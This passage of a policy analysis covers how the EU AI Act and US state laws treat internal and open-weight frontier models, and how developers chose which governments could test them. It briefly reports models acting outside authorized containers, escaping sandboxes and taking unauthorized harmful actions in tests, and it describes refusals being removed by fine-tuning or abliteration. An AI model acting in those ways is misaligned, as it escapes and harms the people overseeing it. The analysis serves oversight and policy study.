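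A further exception, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a system enters service. Apollo Research notes that the exception's precise scope remains undefined. It could matter a great deal for incidents like those of July 2026, in which the models were being tested. A developer could argue that the Act never applies to a prototype that stays in testing. If a model is already covered by the Act, however, its developer must manage systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before release.

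Pistillo's employer would probably gain business if the broad reading won, but the memorandum sets out the opposing arguments fairly and calls the issue an open question. If the Act covers internal models, companies that signed the Code must evaluate them for the ability to automate AI research. If it does not, the AI Office may be unable to demand access to a model until its developer sells it, builds it into a product or gives it away.

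### "Extensively" and the quarterly summaries

California and New York require a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also state in its incident reports whether internal use was involved.

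Neither statute defines "extensively". Suppose 2,000 Larkfield employees use a new model to draft emails, while five researchers let another model run training experiments around the clock. The first use is more extensive if the word refers to the number of users, and the second if it refers to influence on the company's next model. Larkfield can choose whichever meaning suits it, and the state may never learn which one it chose. The word matters less for the quarterly summaries, which cover internal use whether or not it is extensive.

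The summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular look inside the companies, but a new model can do a lot of work in the three months between them. The developer also sends only its own conclusions, without test data or incident logs, and the state has no procedure for checking them. Kwon and Casper list possible improvements, without advocating them, such as requiring developers to supply the underlying evidence and setting criteria for an adequate assessment.

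Without outside checks, the state depends heavily on employees to report problems. California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An ordinary engineer who noticed an internal model behaving strangely might therefore lack protection, although engineers are the most likely to work with it. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law has no equivalent protection.

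In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The order does not amend SB 53, but agencies could adopt a working definition of "extensively" or specify what a useful summary contains.

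The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Very similar duties will begin in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois audit, which starts later, could examine whether a company actually assessed its internal use.

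### Disclosures that would measure the gap

The gap between internal and public models is best measured in time. A developer could run the same tests on both and record when each first reached a given score. If Larkfield's internal model passed 70% of a set of research tasks in March and its best public model did so in July, its internal models were four months ahead of its public ones. Tying review to release would be a minor problem if the lag were two or three weeks, but with a lag of six months, as with GPT-4, outsiders would be testing a model that the company might already have replaced.

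This figure is available only in hindsight, and never for a model like Model 2. Developers would therefore also have to report when each frontier model enters internal use, whether they plan to release it, and how its best scores compare with those of their public models.

Two companies with the same lag could run very different risks. It would help to know how much of each company's research computing the models control without a person's approval, what the models can change, and which safeguards are off. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment suggest that developers may resist publishing such details.

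Incident counts are useful only alongside the number of runs searched. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That figure was provisional because the search had missed the transcripts containing the January incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, though Claude did much of the reading.

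Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public. In a September letter, Casar complained that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. It is reasonable to ask every frontier developer the same question, and a regulator could require an answer without approving or testing any models.

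Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some of this from the public, because announcing an unusually capable model invites people to steal it. METR accepts that secrecy gives some protection. A regulator could receive the information at once, and the public could see it a few months later. Anthropic's August risk report already had a shorter delay, since it described the company as of 15 July. Mowshowitz considers even one month a long time at the current pace. He also notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

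## Whether open-weight release escapes review or widens it

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine the model, including people the company would never have invited. Defenders of open release stress this wider scrutiny. But the company also loses most of its power to act on what those people find, and critics stress that loss of control.

### What a developer can no longer do

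A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can add a filter, ban an account, replace the model or switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, the order could not have had this effect, because copies would have been on computers that Anthropic did not control.

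Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Another method, abliteration, takes less compute and suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusal. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded them. Once one person shares a version without safeguards, anyone can download it.

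Suppose Larkfield releases a closed model and an open-weight model, and a researcher later finds that both have a serious fault that lets a malicious web page take control of the model. Larkfield can repair the closed model for every customer at once. It can publish corrected weights for the open model just as quickly, but each company running the old weights has to install the new ones itself. Most have a reason to, since the fault threatens them, but some will be slow or never hear of it.

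If the fault is that the model reliably helps people make a dangerous pathogen, Larkfield can block such requests to the closed model and search its logs for people who have already asked for this help. It has no logs for the open model, and the people it most needs to stop will keep the old version, so finding this kind of fault on day 30 is too late to do much good.

### What the law exempts

The EU AI Act's exemptions for free and open-source models mostly cover paperwork. According to the European Commission, qualifying developers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. Qualifying developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and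 information on use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model without monetization. Some open-weight models may not qualify. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published Kimi K3 under a custom license, according to TechInformed.

This relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must meet the Act's duties even if they are based abroad or refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did.

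The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations leaves a gap, however. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities with less compute, and the teacher's training does not count toward the student's total. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after it recognizes the danger.

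A person who modifies an open model becomes responsible for the new version only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkfield's model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶. If the modifier can't estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

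Removing safeguards takes far less compute. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly a fifth of the lower limit and under 1% of the higher one. The Commission could still argue that stripping the safeguards changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third rule is only indicative. But under the rule as it stands, someone who makes a model dangerous this way will usually have no obligations to the AI Office under the general-purpose model rules.

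California, New York and Illinois already define deployment to include publishing weights, so the size tests matter more to open developers than that definition. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). If the doubling continued, revenue would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so Z.ai would become a "large frontier developer" only in 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits.

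A company that gives its best model away tends to earn less from it, so a revenue test indirectly favors open developers. Meta and Alibaba are exceptions because they have large revenues from other businesses. It is also unclear how a state would collect a penalty from a foreign developer with no American office.

The unpublished US framework under the June order seems to exempt open-weight models, according to unnamed people who know its contents. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities. *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, adds that Chinese companies' open models are exempt too.

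Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) is worded broadly enough that it could be read as ruling out tests after release too. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

One possible reason for the exemption is that open models are less capable. They do not yet match the top American models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But in July UK AISI estimated that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

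If Larkfield submitted a closed model for review in January because of its hacking skill, an equally skilled open model could appear between May and August without any federal review. The lag would help defenders by giving them time to repair the weaknesses that the closed model revealed, though they might not use it.

The exemption was a defeat for Dario Amodei, who had called for compulsory government review of both kinds of model. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others had signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. According to a reply in Tech Policy Press, the signatories were right to oppose a ban on open models, but their campaign "overshot its mark" because opposing a ban is no reason to exempt those models from duties to reduce risk. The lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access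 to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Testing without permission

CAISI did not need Z.ai's cooperation to examine GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Z.ai could not refuse access, shorten the test or redact the results.

Tse and colleagues describe other advantages. Researchers can examine an open model's internal activity, which an ordinary API hides, and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Organizations can adapt the model and run it on their own computers, so sensitive data stays on site. Z.ai, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, is an interested party. But the practical advantages don't depend on who lists them, and the framework also states the drawbacks openly.

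Test results for open-weight models can also stay valid for longer. A hosted model may change between tests, but a downloaded copy doesn't, so a second team can repeat the first team's test on exactly the same version. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions and repeatable attacks among the benefits of open weights. However, the software used with a model improves, and better tools may get more out of the same weights a year later.

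Defenders are right that open weights remove the developer's veto over testing. But outside testing begins too late to prevent the release, and nobody has a duty to do it. The largest open models also need expensive hardware and considerable expertise, which limits the number of independent testers. Tse and colleagues take some comfort from these requirements because they also limit serious misuse to well-resourced attackers. Most open releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders can study the finished model but can't reproduce its training.

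### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, after testing them for deliberate misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are usually wrong to measure how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, because an attacker can retrain the model. OpenAI's team therefore retrained the model itself before release. It assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough to build a similar model from scratch.

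They first rewarded the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser, expert data and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

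The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other biology benchmarks. It did worse than human experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

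As an outside check, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests in partnership with OpenAI. On average, the retrained versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. These results are slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which the model mostly trailed o3, and they show the value of a second set of tests. OpenAI still made the judgment itself. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the misuse tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

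Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the biological abilities of existing open models. They found that on most tests, another open model scored at or near the same level. They retrained gpt-oss for misuse but not the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

Measuring added risk is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equal one is already public. It works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points above the last, each can call its own contribution small, even though the best open model has improved by 30 points. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed "High" level guards against this, whereas comparison with rivals alone would not.

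The tests also cast some doubt on filtering training data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Removing a model's refusals cannot restore knowledge it never learned. But OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, and gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Filtering can therefore achieve little even if it is hard to remove, though stricter filtering might work better.

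The same document prioritizes testing before release for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harmful purposes. OpenAI's work shows that a well-funded developer can do this testing. No law specifically requires it, although the EU's duty to evaluate systemic-risk models could arguably include it.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations show what review after release can achieve. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference appeared mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored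 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, its evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's figures made its model look better than it was. The evaluation measured capability and cost but not safeguards, so it is not evidence about safety. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in earlier CAISI tests of safeguards, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

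CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June, with hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known attacks never hijacked it while it worked as an agent. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software flaws, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

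These results give a lower limit on the danger because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place. CAISI noted that users who run the model themselves can remove these refusals. The government's review therefore did not test a retrained version of the model, a step OpenAI had considered essential a year earlier. This omission matters more for biology, where a retrained version might answer more questions and answer them better, than for hacking, where the model rarely refused.

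CAISI dated its report 8 July, 22 days after the release, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the published version appeared at least 31 days after anyone could download the model. That is outside the 30-day window in the June order. CAISI could still inform users by then, but it was too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

Testers had a better opportunity with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. K3 completed the 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 exercises on flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never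 gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

K3 was therefore well behind the frontier. But K3, which would soon be free to download, finished that network attack once, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

Moonshot then published the weights. The agencies did not advise against it, and their report mentions no change Moonshot made in response. Still, the sequence suggests a practical compromise in which a developer offers a model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights only after outsiders have tested it. This would delay open release by a few weeks, during which the developer could still change its mind. However, because of how K3 was hosted, the agencies could run only some of their tests, and a full misuse test would require early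 access to the weights.

### Publishing weights without skipping tests

The decision to publish weights is separate from the decision to test, as these four releases show.

| Model | Developer's own safety results | Outside tests | When outsiders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology and hacking, including versions retrained for misuse | SecureBio: biology | Before release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stated in CAISI's report | CAISI: capability and cost | After release |
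| GLM-5.2 | None on hacking, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI | CAISI: capability, agent security and safeguards | After release |
| Kimi K3 | Not stated in the joint assessment | UK AISI and CAISI: hacking | After launch, before the planned release of the weights |

Of the three 2026 rows, only the one for GLM-5.2 clearly shows whether the developer published its own safety and security results. CAISI looked for results in three areas and found that the developer, Z.ai, had published none. Z.ai may have run tests without publishing the results, and the finding doesn't cover DeepSeek or Moonshot.

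Z.ai has since endorsed a stricter standard in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November. The framework recommends that open developers set lower capability thresholds for taking action than closed developers do, because open developers have no controls to fall back on after release. What Z.ai publishes with its next models will show whether it follows this advice.

Closed developers can skip tests too, and outsiders have a harder time replacing a closed model's missing results. If Z.ai publishes no safety results for an open-weight model, CAISI can produce its own, but outsiders testing a closed model can do only what an ordinary customer can unless the developer grants them more access.

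### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair comparison would pair open and closed models of similar ability, released at about the same time. For each model, researchers would record how much outside testing took place before and after launch, which serious faults it found, and how quickly the developer released a fix. They would also track how much of the model's use had moved to the fixed version after one, three and twelve months. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting access, measured behavior and documentation separately, and warns that closed developers disclose less. Without that separation, an open model could look worse because more people had examined it.

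Outsiders may find faults sooner in an open model, but repairs reach its users more slowly. In a hypothetical case, outsiders find a fault in Larkfield's open model on day 30, and the company publishes a repair the next day. Fewer people can examine the closed model, so the same fault goes unnoticed there until day 60, and Larkfield repairs it for everyone on day 61. Over a year, the closed model has 61 days of full exposure. If 30% of the open model's use stays on the faulty version, its exposure is equivalent to 31 + 0.3 × 334 ≈ 131 full days. The open model has less exposure than the closed one only if less than about 9% of its use stays unrepaired.

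For a fault that endangers the model's own users, 9% may be achievable, because they want the repair. For a dangerous ability, what matters is the share of malicious users who give up the old version, which is probably close to zero. Open release could therefore be safer for ordinary defects and more dangerous for weapons knowledge. Data on how quickly users install repairs would test the claim about defects. The claim about dangerous abilities depends on whether developers find those abilities before publication, since later repairs can't make up for missing them.

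## Whether developers choose their reviewers by country

Anyone can download an open-weight model from almost anywhere, but a closed model is available only where its developer offers it. The developer of a closed model therefore has some say over which governments' rules apply to it and which governments' experts examine it. People who accuse AI companies of shopping for lenient countries often treat three different acts as one: moving headquarters or staff, keeping a product out of a market with strict rules, and giving one government's testers a model that the company withholds from another's.

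Developers can often change which rules apply to them by keeping a product out of a market, but seldom by moving to another country. Their choice of which governments can examine a model matters most where review is voluntary, because a government with no legal right of access needs the developer's consent.

### Why moving rarely helps

Slaughter and May explain that the EU AI Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. If Larkfield moved from California to Singapore and kept selling to customers in Germany, its duties under the Act would stay the same. A European developer that left the EU but kept its customers there could gain a duty, because some foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU.

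The same problem arises within the United States. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's SB 53, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, replied that developers could not avoid SB 1047 by relocating, because it covered any company doing business in California.

Moving can help a developer avoid a law that depends on where people build or use a model. New York's law applies to models that a company develops or operates in the state. If only Larkfield's New York office worked on an unreleased model, transferring that work to Texas might take the model outside the law. A government may also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in its territory.

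### What keeping a product out of Europe achieves

If Larkfield never offers its model in the EU, the AI Office has no clear right to examine the model unless one of the broader readings of the Act that Pistillo discusses is correct. Slaughter and May expect uncertainty about the Act to delay some features in Europe, and possibly whole products. Running a different model for each region often takes too much computing power, so a company may prefer to leave a region out.

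However, staying out of the EU can cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose Larkfield would earn $400 million a year there, or 20% of its $2 billion revenue. The largest fine it could face for one violation is $60 million, or about 55 days of EU sales. If it could not recover the lost sales later, a longer absence would cost it more revenue than the fine. Fear of a fine therefore does not explain a long absence well. Larkfield might have better reasons to stay out if compliance would delay its launch everywhere, or if it expected the Commission to order the model off the market.

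### A model blocked in Europe but used against European systems

Suppose Larkfield blocks all users in the EU, and a customer in Brazil uses its model to break into a hospital network in Lyon. The Act's rule on output used in the Union might cover the attack, since the code ran in France. The law firm CMS raised this kind of case in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* and found it unclear whether the Act would apply.

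Larkfield would have the better argument under the current text, because the rule about output covers AI systems, not the general-purpose models that developers must evaluate for systemic risk. The rule also has a different purpose. According to Slaughter and May, lawmakers wanted, at least in part, to stop organizations from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results.

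The Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules also help Larkfield, because under them "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger the obligations. A break-in is unauthorized, but it is foreseeable if the model is known for its hacking skill. Slaughter and May add that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough to protect a developer.

CMS thought Anthropic could also rely on the Act's exception for research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe can therefore leave European regulators with no right to examine it, even though Europeans remain exposed to attacks that use it.

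### The Mythos releases

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to a small group of partners to find and fix software flaws through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited the release because of the model's hacking skill and that its safety policy had not required the limit. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organizations, to examine risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. UK AISI published its results that month, but EU bodies had no access.

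The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its most advanced cyber AI model. By 11 May it had held four or five meetings with the company without success, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to the Commission that month to call for access.

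On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Testing began more than three months later, in September. US export controls blocked foreign users for part of that time, but Washington had lifted them by early July. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that neither side had disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders could not tell which safeguards were on.

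Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it before launch, although comparable US organizations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the claim that this was the first time a major model had been kept from UK AISI before launch. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

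UK AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which went on general release the same day with stronger safeguards. But those safeguards block many of the requests that testers use to measure dangerous skills, and testing after launch comes too late to change what the first customers receive.

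*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI was well placed to check this improvement because its own tests had exposed the problem in Mythos 5, so the missing test could have been useful.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released two days earlier. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) noted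 that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about it.

UK AISI then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Anthropic released that model in November (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). 凤凰网 adds that UK AISI's December findings also covered a newer model, code-named Derwent, whose developer UK AISI did not disclose. The break in UK AISI's access at Mythos 5.1 therefore looks temporary, but access still depends on consent and could end again.

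### Who decided, and why

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, so the reason is unconfirmed.

**Pressure from Washington** has the most evidence behind it. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirms the September request, which reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this its policy for "every new frontier model". When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that only US organizations had access and that it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners.

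The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes a similar report from CNBC, in which two unnamed people said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners who receive their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary.

None of this proves that officials asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 in particular. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. If the American policy covered every new model, US agencies may have finished testing Astra first, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than OpenAI because it had already clashed with the administration over military use and export controls.

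Security is another possible reason. Ticong reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions in UK AISI's cyber tests, and that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterward. UK AISI had also paused its riskiest tests, so Mythos 5.1 came out while both organizations were tightening their controls. But UK AISI still tested Astra despite the pause, and it could have tested Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without giving the model internet access.

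Reviewer quality might explain why Anthropic favored Britain over the EU in April. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucracy. Law considered UK AISI proven and the EU's AI Office unproven. But Schaefer also reported that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds, so Anthropic may have had limited freedom to choose. Quality is a weak explanation for Anthropic's decision in September to keep Mythos 5.1 from the more experienced British testers. Miles Brundage called that decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

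Anthropic may also have made the choice itself. It says it decided to limit the first release to selected partners. There is no public evidence that it avoided UK AISI for fear of an unfavorable result, and the two stayed in contact. On 23 October, each published its own independent analysis of the summer's testing incident alongside the other's.

The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic in public. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson who pointed to the Astra test and said UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

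Britain had little else to offer, since UK AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain should stop building its strategy around UK AISI. McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see early access by foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A British law could penalise companies that sell in Britain for refusing access, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding the transfer.

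### OpenAI's approach to Europe

OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cyber model in May, while the talks over Mythos were stalled. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make the offer. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU's access to Mythos remained uncertain.

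In September, ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. It had waited five months after the first Mythos announcement for access to Mythos 5. The Astra case shows that an American company could cooperate quickly with a European agency, at least when Washington did not prevent it. The two cases are not fully comparable, however, because Astra was on general release, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected partners.

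ENISA's access also had a different purpose from a release review, because Project Glasswing gives organizations a model so that they can strengthen their defenses. ENISA's tests may produce useful evidence about the model's dangers, but they started after Mythos 5 was already in use, and it is unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, a developer with a model on the EU market can no longer treat a formal request from the AI Office as optional. The Commission can evaluate the model and, under Article 91 of the AI Act, demand documents and other information. Before demanding information, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about matters such as internal tests and safeguards. Article 93 lets it request safety measures or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

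These powers give the EU more formal authority over a model's release than Britain or the United States has, but they do not require the AI Office to test every model. The Office also needs staff to use them. The Next Web reports that the Office began enforcement with 36 staff. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Even before August, some AI Office officials thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites.

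Mythos could have been an early test of the new powers. In April the case for jurisdiction was weak because Anthropic had not offered Mythos Preview to the public anywhere. The case became stronger once Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards. If Fable is on the EU market, the AI Office can argue that its right to examine the model includes testing it with those safeguards off. The same argument applies to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system card names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in Europe, so the Commission would also have a company in the EU to take action against.

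The Commission does not appear to have made that argument publicly, and no compulsory evaluation or fine under these powers was publicly known by early December. ENISA's access followed an agreement made in June, two months before the Commission's power to demand a model under Article 92 took effect. The new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to honor the agreement, though the Commission has not said so. The Next Web cites Article 55 in describing ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act at work, but that article sets out developers' duties, not the Commission's power to demand a model.

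### Threats to leave and products held back

Developers have threatened to leave strict jurisdictions much more often than they have left. They have more often held products back from Europe, but usually because of laws unrelated to external safety review.

| Case | Law or dispute at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suggests it might leave the EU, May 2023 | Draft AI Act | Not carried out; Altman denied any plan to leave two days later |
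| Google leaves the EU out of the launch of its Bard chatbot, 2023 | Privacy | Carried out, then reversed after about four months |
| Meta withholds Llama models that process images from EU-based developers, 2024 | Uncertainty over regulation, especially privacy | Carried out through the license |
| Apple withholds new AI features for iPhones from the EU, 2024 | Competition | Carried out, then reversed in spring 2025 |
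| Meta refuses to sign the EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | AI Act | Carried out; Meta stayed in the EU |
| OpenAI executives reportedly discuss leaving California, 2025 | The company's restructuring | Not carried out; OpenAI committed to stay |

The closest case to a threat to escape AI regulation came in 2023, when Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. The company instead opened an office in Dublin later that year. Altman may have meant the remark as a bargaining position or as a statement about what was technically possible, but either way it is evidence of lobbying rather than of a developer leaving to avoid regulation.

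In California, too, warnings that companies would leave have outnumbered departures. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so nobody learned whether it would have driven companies away. SB 53 requires less of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after it took effect. Elon Musk did move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and pupils' gender identity.

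Meta's refusal to sign the Code is different because it changed what Meta promised without changing where it did business. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Slaughter and May agree that the codes of practice appear to go further than the Act in many areas, and note that signing does not conclusively prove compliance. A company could reasonably refuse to sign for those reasons.

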